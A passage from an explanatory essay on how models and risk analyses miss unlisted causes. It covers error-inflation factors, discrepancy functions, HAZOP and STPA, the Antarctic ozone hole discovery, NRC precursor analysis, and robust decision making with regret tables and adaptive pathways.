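| 1 (physical measurements) | 3.8 | 89 to 111 |
| 3 (population and energy projections) | about 8.1 | 76 to 124 |

Shlyakhter advised analysts to apply the factor last and to state it openly, so that others can reverse it. He also used the method to estimate the cancer risk to children who swallow soil containing benzene. With a *u* of 1, it gave about the same upper limit as the older practice of multiplying pessimistic values for each input. He regarded the agreement as a coincidence and warned that the older practice may not be cautious enough in other cases.

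Even the widened intervals don't account for the worst errors, because Shlyakhter excluded any result that was off by ten standard deviations or more, to keep out major mistakes. An omitted cause can easily produce an error that large. The exclusion left only 114 of the 164 countries in the population data.

The correction is also a multiple of the reported error. For the balance that reads 0.1 grams too high, it therefore only delays the point at which the interval excludes the true weight, as a fixed learning rate does. After 10,000 readings, the interval extends 0.038 grams to either side when *u* is 1 and 0.081 grams when *u* is 3, and neither interval contains the true weight.

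### A curve for the model's error

Scientists who simulate a physical system can add a term for the simulation's own error. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed doing so with a discrepancy function, written δ(*x*), which can vary with the conditions *x*. O'Hagan often explains it with a simple machine that turns effort into work. The model says that work is proportional to effort and leaves out friction. With the discrepancy added, measurement *i* is

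zᵢ = βxᵢ + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here β is the machine's efficiency without friction, xᵢ is the effort and εᵢ is random measurement error. Nobody knows the shape of δ, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior. This is a probability distribution over curves, which usually take similar values at nearby inputs. The analyst chooses how large and how smooth the curves are likely to be, and usually assumes δ is zero on average.

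Suppose the true efficiency is 0.65, but friction reduces the work done at effort *x* to 0.65*x* / (1 + *x*/20). Someone who ignores friction and fits a straight line through the origin to measurements at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 gets an efficiency of about 0.56. More measurements at those efforts only make the wrong estimate more precise, as happens with any misspecified model.

Adding δ widens the interval for β, but, as with the balance's offset, the data alone cannot separate β from δ. A prior centred on zero favours small discrepancies, so it pulls the estimate of β towards 0.56, the slope of the best-fitting line. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) showed in *Learning about Physical Parameters* that including the discrepancy gave good predictions within the range of the data, but they recovered the true parameter only when they also included realistic information about the discrepancy.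 An engineer could supply such information, for instance that friction never increases the work and reduces it very little when the effort is small.

Predictions outside the measured range have the same problem. Far from the data, a discrepancy with an average of zero returns to zero, so the model's original error comes back. At an effort of 10, the fitted line gives about 5.6 units of work, while the machine delivers 4.3.

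The discrepancy term can therefore represent a missing cause that varies with the inputs, even if nobody has named it. To estimate the physical parameter correctly, though, someone must already know roughly how the missing cause behaves. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a guide for users of statistical software, describes the term as a tool with no "true" value of its own, and assessing it as difficult and subtle.

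### Choosing what to compare with

A common objection to all these methods is that each needs a reference class, a set of past cases that somebody has judged similar enough to the present one. The choice is easy to overlook in the simplest cases. Three of the 12 causes seen once in the incident log might be failures of different valves. If an analyst records them as a single cause, "valve failure", only nine causes seen once remain, and the estimate falls from 6 to 4.5 per cent although the plant has not changed.

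Shlyakhter tells analysts to use the data set that "most closely resembles" their own, but several may fit. For example, a forecast of how far polluted groundwater will spread in fifty years uses physical measurements but is also a long-range projection. The interval extends about 3.8 or 8.1 standard deviations to either side, depending on which data set the analyst chooses. Ord and colleagues likewise had to use retractions in biomedicine as a guide to errors in particle physics.

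The choice of comparison can change the answer much more than refining the formulas can. Suppose a PRA puts the chance of losing a new rocket at 1 in 500. The table of margins gives a total of 1 in 100 with a ratio of 4 and 1 in 50 with a ratio of 9. In the launch record that Benjamin and colleagues compiled, new systems failed in 28 per cent of their first five launches, which suggests a chance of more than 1 in 4. The more unusual the rocket is, the less reason there is to prefer one of these comparisons, and the larger the omissions are likely to be.

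Everett and Dezfuli answer that most engineering is evolutionary, so there is typically a consensus about what failure rate is reasonable, even for a new system. They add that an ordinary PRA avoids the choice only by assuming that its list is complete. This is a fair argument for including the correction, since experience with launchers gives little support for a ratio of zero on a first flight, but it helps less in choosing between 4 and 9. If NASA will tolerate a total risk of 1 in 100, the rocket in the example just passes with a ratio of 4 and fails with 9. The main difference between those two rows is whether the project is under "significant" or "extreme" time pressure, and the managers who judge that may also be the ones who set the schedule.

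## Finding what was left out

Multiplying a rocket's calculated risk by five may give NASA a better total, but engineers still won't know what to fix. Once people identify the missing cause, they can measure it, correct for it or remove it, as the physicists at LEP did with the trains.

### Changing the conditions

An experimenter who suspects that temperature affects a result can test this by changing the temperature, but an influence that no one suspects is harder to find. Bailey quotes the physicist N. Ernest Dorsey, who wrote that scientists change every condition that might affect the result, and some that probably don't, "pushing the change well beyond any that seems at all likely".

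Exaggerating a change in conditions makes its effect detectable with fewer readings. Suppose a balance's readings have a standard deviation of 1 gram and rise by 0.01 grams for every degree the room warms. If a laboratory compares two batches of readings made one degree apart, it needs about 180,000 readings per batch for the expected difference to reach three standard errors. With ten degrees between the batches, 1,800 per batch are enough.

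Changing conditions that seem irrelevant helps because some of them bring many other changes with them. When someone repeats a measurement at night, the traffic outside, the temperature of the building and the load on the electricity supply are different too, and the person doesn't have to list any of them. A difference between day and night results can therefore reveal an influence that the model left out, such as a nearby railway.

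If the results disagree and the researchers find out why, they can fix the fault and take new data, or monitor the effect and correct for it. If they cannot find out why, Bailey explains, they have to widen the error bar to cover the disagreement. He cites Thompson and Ellison, who call such unexplained scatter "dark uncertainty". In 6 of the 28 comparisons between national laboratories that they studied, the results scattered more than five times as widely as the stated uncertainties implied. Those laboratories had left something out of their accounts of their errors, but the scatter alone does not show what.

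Agreement between laboratories does not rule out an error they all share, because that error cancels out when their results are compared. Anyone who repeated Millikan's oil-drop experiment using his value for the viscosity of air would have made the same error in the electron's charge. Only a method that did not depend on that value could have revealed the error.

Physicists value repeating a measurement with a second method more than repeating it with the same one. But two measurements are never fully independent, because nobody can replace all the apparatus, methods, theory and people between them. The laboratories in Bailey's interlaboratory studies worked separately, yet they often used the same kinds of instrument and the same procedures and equations.

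### Searching a design

Engineers cannot vary the conditions of a machine they haven't built, but they can go through its design with a set of prompts, and the prompts affect what they find. A fault tree starts from an accident and leads analysts back to its causes, which in practice are mostly parts that break. Two other methods start from something other than an accident.

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team states what should happen in each section of a plant and combines this with a fixed list of guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as" and "other than". For a pipe that carries cooling water, the combinations include "no flow", "more flow", "reverse flow" and "something as well as water". The team then asks what could cause each deviation and what its effects would be.

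The words can lead a team to a cause that nobody had in mind. The simple plant whose analysts forgot the river might have a drain from its basement to the riverbank. "Reverse flow" prompts the team to ask what could push water back up the drain, and a high river is an obvious answer. The team would still have to include the drain among the pipes it examines.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that analysts who look for failures miss accidents in which every part works as specified. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its computer was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The legs vibrated when they unfolded, as engineers expected, and the sensors registered the vibration as a landing.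 The software requirements did not mention the vibration, so the computer stopped the engines about 40 metres up, and the lander hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour.

An STPA team first decides which losses it wants to prevent. It then draws the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives information back. For each command, the team asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too short or too long a time. For example, the command to shut down the engines is dangerous while the lander is in the air.

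The last step is to work out how the dangerous situation could arise. Practitioners had complained that this step was improvised, so Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, set out four classes of scenario, one for each part of the loop.

| Where the problem lies | Example for the lander |
|---|---|
| The controller's decision | The sensors correctly show that the lander is in the air, but the computer shuts down the engines |
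| The information it receives | The sensors indicate a landing while the lander is in the air |
| The path of the command | The computer sends no shutdown command, but the engines receive one |
| The process itself | The engines receive no shutdown command, but stop anyway |

The team writes down all four before looking for detailed causes. The first row suggests a rule that the computer must never stop the engines without a current landing signal, and the real software lacked that rule. Thomas contrasts this with an imagined assessment in which all three sensors would have to fail together, at odds of one in a billion. That figure could be correct but irrelevant, because the sensors were working when they sent the false signals.

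The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods comes largely from its developers. Leveson and Thomas state that in many comparisons it found every scenario that fault trees, HAZOP and similar methods found, and many more, often involving software, at much lower cost. They do not name the studies for this claim, but refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops. Thomas lists 14 trials of his more formal procedure between 2016 and 2024, and reports that every one uncovered serious scenarios that people had overlooked. Six of the trials are MIT theses, and at least five others involved Thomas or MIT. The rest come from the US Army, Qualcomm and Google.

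Fresh experts taking a second look at a design would probably find something new whatever method they used. A fairer trial of STPA would give a second team the same time with a fault tree, and would also count what STPA missed. The most persuasive comparisons that Leveson and Thomas describe involve systems that had already had an accident, which the analysts had not been told about. In some of these, only STPA found the cause.

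Thomas also notes that his procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and he is unsure whether it takes longer to carry out. He says its advantages include letting analysts check for gaps and perhaps even prove that their scenarios cover everything. Any such proof would cover only what the diagram includes. In another of the handbook's examples, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. After the cars travelled on ferries in Washington State, none of them would start. The method would have prompted the company to ask when a car might move without a thief, but someone would still have had to think of ferries.

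### The ozone hole

Sometimes the first sign of an omission is an observation that the model rules out. The Antarctic ozone hole is the best-known example, although the usual account of its discovery is partly wrong.

Ozone in the stratosphere, between about 10 and 50 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage living things. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, as a growing source of chlorine there. Chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

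Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy many more ozone molecules. But the second step needs a free oxygen atom, and free oxygen atoms are scarce in the lower stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. Most chlorine was also thought to be held in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. The models therefore predicted the greatest damage near 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that global ozone would fall by 5 to 9 per cent in a century if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate (Douglass, Newman and Solomon 2014, *The Antarctic ozone hole*).

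These models included only reactions between gases and left out reactions on the surfaces of solid or liquid particles. Many were also one-dimensional, meaning they described a single column of air. That column was typically at 30° north, the latitude of Cairo, so the models did not represent Antarctica. According to *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985), people often accepted the results of one-dimensional models by default as estimates for the whole globe.

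Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin worked for the British Antarctic Survey, which had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s. In May 1985 they reported that October ozone had dropped by about 30 per cent. The loss was far larger than forecast, came decades early, and occurred in a place, a season and a layer of the atmosphere where no study had expected it. They suspected that chlorine was the cause and that the extreme cold made Antarctica unusually sensitive to it.

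An American satellite, Nimbus-7, had been measuring ozone over the same continent since 1978. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, give a different account from the popular story that NASA's software threw away the low readings as errors and NASA found the hole in its own archive only after the British paper appeared.

The software estimated ozone by comparing the ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere with 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. One hundred units of ozone would form a layer a millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The software could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them but did not delete them. Processing ran about nine months late, so the data for October 1983 went through in June 1984. Bhartia and McPeters recall that the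 team found the large number of flagged readings within hours and analysed them within days.

The satellite team first suspected its instrument, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled that out. The team then compared the readings with ground measurements from the South Pole. The station had reported about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's figure, but it later retracted the data because someone had read the wrong channels on the station's instrument. Better data arrived in October 1984 and agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague, where it showed the first map of the hole in August 1985, three months after the British paper.

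The summary that Bhartia and McPeters submitted in 1984 supports their account, which they wrote more than thirty years later in defense of their own team. Gavin Schmidt published a copy of the summary in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). Schmidt, a climate scientist who also works for NASA, had often told the popular story before he checked it. He dates the start of the processing to August 1984, two months later than Bhartia and McPeters do.

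Joseph Farman gave a more critical account. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Schmidt's post, he said that the software was flagging about 70 per cent of the October data and that nobody was looking. But he also said that NASA had not deleted the data and knew about the losses in about January 1985. Both sides therefore agree that the readings survived and that NASA knew before the British published, but they disagree about how soon anyone paid attention.

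The popular story is right that the software could not process such low values until the team extended the set of profiles downwards by extrapolation. But the delay had more to do with people and institutions. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of the three British authors, wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre about readings of around 200 units and asked whether satellites could confirm them. Wallops did not run the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone there passed his question to the centre that did. Halley's data were not in the international archive that NASA used for checking. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had reported low ozone over another Antarctic station in 1984, but his conference paper got little attention.

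### Identifying the missing chemistry

The fall in ozone had more than one possible explanation. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Solomon, 1999) reviews two rivals to the chlorine theory. One was that air poor in ozone was rising from below, but gases used to trace air movement showed that the air over Antarctica was sinking in spring. The other was that a burst of solar activity had produced nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. That theory required unusually high levels of nitrogen oxides, but measurements found unusually low levels.

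In 1986 Solomon and colleagues proposed that the missing reactions took place on polar stratospheric clouds, which form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. On the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas splits into atoms as soon as the spring sun reaches it. The nitrogen ends up in nitric acid, so it can no longer bind the chlorine again. This explained why the ozone loss came in spring, was worst in the coldest place, and occurred between about 12 and 25 kilometres, the height of the clouds.

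The corrected theory was still incomplete, because the cycle that Solomon and colleagues had emphasised could not destroy enough ozone early enough in the spring. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina described another that the theory had left out, in which two ClO molecules join and sunlight breaks the pair apart, releasing the chlorine without needing free oxygen atoms. This cycle accounts for about three quarters of the ozone loss, and one involving bromine accounts for about a fifth.

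Measurements then settled the question. Instruments on the ground and on aircraft found about one part per billion of ClO at altitudes near 20 kilometres, roughly 100 times the amount expected from gas reactions alone. Laboratory experiments confirmed that the cloud reaction runs quickly on ice. Researchers kept revising their picture of the clouds for another decade. They first assumed water ice, then added solid particles containing nitric acid, and then found evidence of liquid droplets.

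Much of what the models lacked was already on record. Robert Falcon Scott described a brilliant iridescent cloud in his Antarctic diary in August 1911. In the late 1970s John Noxon measured a steep drop in nitrogen dioxide towards the poles. Nobody could explain it at the time, but the same cloud chemistry causes it. Solomon thinks that scientists might have predicted the hole if they had understood this drop in the early 1980s. That is plausible, but she is judging in hindsight, and an unexplained drop in one gas is far from a forecast about another.

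### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators want to find what their models left out before an anomaly as large as the ozone hole occurs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore studies precursors, events that could have led to a damaged reactor core if more had gone wrong. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, credits the NRC's programme, which began in 1979, with pioneering the field.

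The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the idea to the committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978 and wanted analysts to make more use of operating experience. The inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island reached a similar conclusion. Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC, and reviewers at a national laboratory compare each report with a list of criteria, such as the loss of a safety system. In 2024 there were 165 reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The reviewers set aside 141 and sent 24 for analysis.

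The analyst puts the event into the NRC's risk model of that plant and calculates how close it came to an accident. In the simple plant, the chance of core damage after a grid failure is normally 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.001 + 0.002, or about 1 in 300. If the grid fails while one generator is under repair, it becomes 0.02 + 0.001 + 0.002, or about 1 in 43. If the grid holds but the generator is out of action for 30 days, the analyst instead calculates the added risk over that period:

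0.05 × (0.02 − 0.02 × 0.02) × 30/365 ≈ 0.00008

The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

Analyzing a precursor can change the model as well as grade the event. The analyst has to represent everything that was wrong at the time, including human errors and equipment out of service for testing, and sometimes the model has no way to represent it. According to the NRC, analysts then add ways one cause can disable several parts, supporting systems the model had left out, actions operators can take to recover a lost function, and other routes to a safe shutdown. The last two lower the calculated risk, so analyzing precursors also corrects omissions that made a plant look too dangerous.

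This works best for events that the model almost covers. The score comes from the same model that may be incomplete, so a near miss by a route the model omits can look harmless. If the river had once left a few centimetres of water in the simple plant's basement without reaching the generators, an analyst could have dismissed the event because no safety function was lost. One of the screening criteria lets reviewers keep any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage, but they would keep this one only if someone recognised that a higher river could have reached the generators.

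### When a search finds nothing

Each of these searches can show that a list was incomplete. None of them can show that it is now complete, because finding nothing is only as informative as the search was likely to succeed. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a serious cause is missing, and *d* the probability that the search would find it. After a search that finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

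P(cause missing | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If the probability *p* that a model has left out a cause is one half, and a search that would catch 80 per cent of such causes finds nothing, the probability falls to about 17 per cent. If the search could not have caught the cause, as when two laboratories share an assumption, the probability stays at one half.

*d* is hard to know, but engineers can estimate it roughly by having two teams search the same design separately. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the hazards, there are 15 / 0.6 = 25 in total. The teams found 23 between them, so about two remain unfound.

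That estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Teams with the same training tend to find the same hazards, so their lists overlap more and the estimate of what both missed is too low. If the two lists matched exactly, the estimate would be zero, even if both teams had missed the river.

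## Choosing a policy when the list of futures is incomplete

Searching for omissions can lengthen a list of possible futures but cannot show that the list is complete, and a government that needs a reservoir or a sea wall has to decide anyway. Since the 1990s, policy analysts have developed ways of choosing policies without a forecast. They look for policies that do tolerably well in thousands of different futures, but those futures come from a model that somebody has to write, and that model can also leave things out.

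### How analysts came to speak of deep uncertainty

The Channel Tunnel illustrates why forecasts can deserve distrust. According to Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, most studies of how many passengers the tunnel would attract left out low-cost airlines and the ferry companies' price changes. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast.

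Many of the new methods came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that did much of its work for the military. In the early 1980s, RAND was building detailed computer simulations of combat. In the same handbook, Robert Lempert, who helped develop these methods, recalls that after a British task force set out for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight they could get from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

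In 1993 Steven Bankes, also at RAND, proposed an answer based on exploratory models, which show what would follow if a particular set of guesses were true. He distinguished these from models that gather established facts and can stand in for the real system. We can learn little about the future from one exploratory run, but thousands of runs can show which guesses a decision depends on.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), they defined it as ignorance or disagreement about the right model, probabilities or values. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi, in their *Introduction* (2022), prefer the term "severe uncertainty" and also include doubt about which theory of rational choice is correct and about the ethical questions that uncertainty raises.

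Deep uncertainty, unlike ontological uncertainty, includes disagreements about values. But analysts often use "deep uncertainty" in a sense that excludes possibilities their models omit. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU*, take it to mean that people can list the possible models, futures and outcomes but cannot rank them by likelihood or importance. Deep uncertainty in this sense resembles Ellsberg's urn B, where the possible colours are known but the odds are not.

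### Location, level and nature

Analysts also lacked a common vocabulary for the uncertainties in a single study. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) proposed one with three dimensions. The first is location, meaning where in the model the uncertainty lies. It can lie in the context (the choice of what the model includes), the model's structure, its computer code, its inputs or its parameters, and all of these contribute to uncertainty about the outcome. The second is nature, meaning whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory. Walker and colleagues note that some writers call the aleatory kind "ontological", in the other sense of that word.

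The third dimension is the level of uncertainty, which runs from complete knowledge, an unattainable ideal, to total ignorance. The examples below are for an imaginary rail tunnel.

| Level | What people know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical uncertainty | The possible outcomes and their probabilities | How passenger numbers vary from day to day |
| Scenario uncertainty | A range of outcomes, but not their probabilities | Whether the economy grows quickly or slowly over 30 years |
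| Recognised ignorance | That they understand the mechanisms too poorly even to build good scenarios | How a barely tested kind of transport will change travel |
| Total ignorance | Not even that something is missing | A competitor nobody has imagined |

Walker and colleagues point out that an analyst who reports only statistical uncertainty, such as an ordinary error bar, assumes that the relationships in the model are roughly right. If they are not, the scheme's deeper levels of uncertainty matter more. But analysts can classify only the uncertainties they have noticed, so they can never fill in the row for total ignorance.

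The 2019 handbook uses a similar scale and divides its deepest level in two. At level 4a people can describe many plausible futures, and at level 4b they know only that they do not know. Methods that test a policy against many futures suit level 4a, because somebody has to describe a future before a computer can simulate it.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making starts with a policy and looks for the futures in which it would fail, whereas traditional analysis predicts the future and then finds the best policy for it. Lempert and colleagues demonstrated each step of the method by asking which environmental policies governments should adopt over ten years to benefit the following century, though they warned that their model was too simple to guide real policy.

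The analysts first list the policies, the uncertain quantities, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. In this study, the relationships came from a simulation called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poor South and tracks their economies, populations and pollution. It had about 40 uncertain inputs, such as the rate of economic growth and the cost of cutting pollution. The analysts used four measures of success because people disagree about how much weight to give the environment and the poorer countries.

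Next, the computer runs every policy in many futures, each a different set of values for the uncertain inputs. To compare the policies, the analysts calculate regret, an idea they took from Leonard Savage, who also took part in the 1962 debate about "something else". The regret of policy *j* in future *f* is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that future:

regret(*j*, *f*) = [best performance of any policy in *f*] − [performance of *j* in *f*]

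A policy is robust if its regret is small in a wide range of futures and on all the measures of success.

The third step is to find the conditions in which a policy fails. Analysts often use an algorithm that searches the runs for a simple combination of conditions, such as fast growth and costly pollution control, that covers most of the failures and few of the successes. The last step is to revise the policy and test it again. In the 2003 study, no policy with a fixed level of effort was robust. Strict pollution targets did better but were too expensive in some futures, so the analysts tried a policy called Safety Valve, which relaxes the targets when they cost too much.

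They then used a computer to search for the future in which Safety Valve had the most regret. It found one with rapid growth, very expensive pollution control, and leaders in the South who cared nothing about human health. Under Safety Valve, pollution grew and epidemics followed. The policy scored −10 per cent on an index of human welfare, compared with −2 per cent for the best policy available, so its regret was 8 points. Public health programmes might have helped, but Wonderland could not represent them.

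Researchers are still refining these steps. One 2025 paper, *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis*, classifies ways of finding where policies fail. Another, *Let decision-makers direct the search for robust solutions*, proposes an interactive method that lets decision-makers guide the search for better policies.

### The future that nobody listed

Robustness depends on which futures are on the list. Suppose a government must choose between policies A, B and C and has thought of three futures. The table gives the cost of each policy, with its regret in brackets.

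| Policy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (6) | 10 (4) | 10 (0) | 6 |
| B | 4 (0) | 6 (0) | 30 (20) | 20 |
| C | 6 (2) | 8 (2) | 12 (2) | 2 |

Policy C is never the cheapest, but it never costs more than 2 above the cheapest, so a government that wants to keep its largest regret small chooses C.

In a fourth future, which nobody had considered, A costs 11, B costs 12 and C costs 25, so their regrets are 0, 1 and 14.

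| Policy | Largest regret, three futures | Largest regret, four futures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 14 |

Policy A now has the smallest maximum regret, and policy C's maximum regret is seven times what it was, even though every number in the first table was correct.

More runs within the original range would not have revealed this. If the costs in every additional future were a weighted average of those in the first three, C's regret would never exceed 2, so C would pass every test even in a million runs.

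Choosing the policy with the lowest worst-case cost in the original three futures would have selected A, whose worst case is 10 compared with 12 for C, but only by luck. If the unlisted future had cost 40 under A and 12 under the other two policies, the same rule would have selected the wrong policy. Any rule that compares only the listed futures ignores costs in the unlisted ones.

Regret also depends on the list of policies. Suppose someone proposes policy D, which costs 40 in the first two futures and 2 in the third. Nobody would choose it, because its regret in the first future is 36. But adding it lowers the best cost in the third future from 10 to 2, which raises the largest regret of A to 8 and of C to 10. The government would then switch from C to A because of a policy it would not adopt.

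Lempert and colleagues write that the method is most vulnerable when the set of futures is not diverse enough, and they advise analysts to include some futures that may be impossible rather than risk leaving out one that matters. The method relies heavily on their expectation that a sufficiently diverse set will contain something close enough to the real future. Whether this expectation holds depends on the model. They considered using International Futures, a much more detailed simulation of the world economy, but its equations assume that markets keep working. It therefore could not produce a future in which markets and institutions collapse, or show which policies would prevent that collapse.

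An omitted cause does less harm if it acts through a quantity the analysts have varied. Forecasters who had tested the Channel Tunnel's finances against a very wide range of passenger numbers would have covered the loss of passengers to low-cost airlines without foreseeing it. The Norwegian researchers who start an event tree from the wave instead of the rockslide use the same approach. The approach fails when the missing cause affects something the model does not contain, or pushes a quantity beyond the range anyone tried.

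### Are the model runs probabilities in disguise?

Bayesians can object that robust decision making uses probabilities without stating them. An analyst who reports that a policy succeeds in 95 per cent of runs has given every run equal weight, and the choice of runs is itself a judgement about what is likely.

How the analyst samples futures can make a large difference to how often a policy fails. Suppose a policy fails whenever the economy grows by less than 2 per cent a year over the next century. If the analyst samples growth rates evenly between 0 and 4 per cent, the policy fails in half the runs. If the analyst instead samples evenly by the final size of the economy, from its present size to about 50 times that, the policy fails in about 13 per cent of the runs, because growth of 2 per cent a year makes the economy only about seven times larger.

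Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that one of their charts implicitly treats all futures as equally important. They reply that probabilities should come at the end of the analysis. They calculate how likely the bad futures would have to be before a decision-maker should choose a different policy, rather than asking experts how likely each future is.

In their study, Safety Valve had a regret of more than 2 per cent in 51 of 2,278 futures. The strongest alternative in those 51 futures was a policy with fixed targets. If each of the 51 is φ times as likely as each of the other 2,227, a policy's average regret is

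(2,227 × *average regret where Safety Valve succeeds* + 51φ × *average regret where it fails*) / (2,227 + 51φ)

Safety Valve has the lower average regret when φ is 1, and the alternative does better only once φ is nearly 10. At φ = 10, the 51 bad futures have a combined probability of about 19 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent if all futures are equally likely. Decision-makers can then decide whether they think the bad futures are that likely.

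This answers much of the objection well, because it replaces dozens of probabilities that nobody knows with one question that people can discuss. Some weighting remains, since the calculation treats all the futures within each group as equally likely. Lempert describes a further step, in which analysts repeat the comparison under many probability distributions and look for a policy that does well under most of them, though they still have to choose the distributions.

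The same calculation works for the three policies. If the first three futures are equally likely, A has a lower average cost than C once the fourth has a probability above about 9 per cent. But the government can calculate that threshold only after someone has described the fourth future. Until then, that future has no model runs and so gets zero weight, just as an unlisted hypothesis gets no weight under Bayes' theorem.

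Lempert and colleagues tried to test their policy, Safety Valve, against surprises invented by a panel of RAND experts. The panel proposed a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and a generation that lived in a virtual world and cared about none of the things people value now. Safety Valve remained the preferred policy in all three cases, although with the breakthrough the choice would change if the bad futures were only five times as likely as the others. Each surprise changed something the model already contained, such as the death rate. The analysts admitted that with more time, or a willingness to change the model more, the experts could probably have found a surprise that made the policy fail.

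### Water in southern California

Water agencies are among the method's users. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, east of Los Angeles, served about 800,000 people in 2007 and expected perhaps 300,000 more by 2025. It got 56 per cent of its water from the ground and 32 per cent from imports. RAND researchers tested the agency's 2005 plan and nine adaptive strategies against climate change and other uncertainties, according to Uncertain Futures, an online collection of case studies.

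Few Californian water agencies had formally included climate change in their plans, according to a RAND brief. RAND researchers ran one agency's plan through many scenarios and used statistics to identify the combinations of assumptions most likely to make it miss its goals. They then looked for actions the agency could add later as new information arrived. An agency that imports a third of its water can use this analysis to see which conditions to prepare for, even if nobody can say how likely they are.

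The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, a larger agency, used the method for a 25-year plan that it updated in 2010. *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* describes how analysts ran an improved version of the district's main planning model many thousands of times to support regular revisions of the plan.

Another RAND study, *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, applied the method to investments the district had already planned. It lists climate change, population change and improvements to the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, a source of imported water, among the uncertainties. The researchers described what the district should monitor but did not develop alternative strategies to compare. A small group of water planners and RAND staff framed the decision, so the list of uncertainties depended on what they thought of. Including other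 people might have lengthened it.

These cases show that agencies can use the method and that it finds weaknesses in their plans, but not that the agencies ended up with better water supplies than they would have had otherwise. In 2019 Lempert still listed more extensive evaluation of the method's effectiveness as future work. Kwakkel and Haasnoot report that two comparisons of robust decision making with info-gap theory, which measures how wrong an estimate can be before a plan fails, found similar but not identical results. Comparisons involving optimisation methods found larger differences. Agreement between two methods that start from the same list of futures is little evidence that the list is complete.

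### Pathways and signposts

A plan can also allow for changes of course. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with two expeditions. James Cook could plot his voyage round the world years in advance, while Meriwether Lewis and William Clark, crossing unexplored western North America, knew that they would meet forks in the road but not where. When uncertainty is great, Walker and colleagues suggest either robust plans, which work in many situations, or adaptive plans, which are easy to change.

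Kwakkel and Haasnoot describe two ways to design an adaptive plan. One is a main plan with extra actions to take if certain warning signs appear. The other, called adaptive pathways, is a sequence of actions, each of which lasts until it no longer meets the plan's goals. The condition in which an action stops meeting those goals is its adaptation tipping point. Planners map the possible next steps in advance but leave the timing open.

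Suppose a sea wall protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and raising the wall takes 15 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the town must start work when the rise reaches 35 centimetres. If it rises by 2 centimetres a year, the town must start at 20 centimetres, because starting at 35 would leave only seven and a half years. The town therefore has to measure both how far the sea has risen and how fast it is rising. These measurements are called signposts, and the values at which the town must act are called triggers.

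Signposts work for uncertainties that somebody has listed. If salt water seeps under the wall and ruins the town's wells, the tide gauge will show nothing unusual. The town might notice sooner if its plan also required a general review every five years. Kwakkel and Haasnoot distinguish such scheduled reviews, known as planned adaptation, from plans with triggers. A trigger can bring a faster response, but a review can address a problem that nobody thought to measure, so a plan with both gives better protection than one with only triggers.

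### How far flexibility protects

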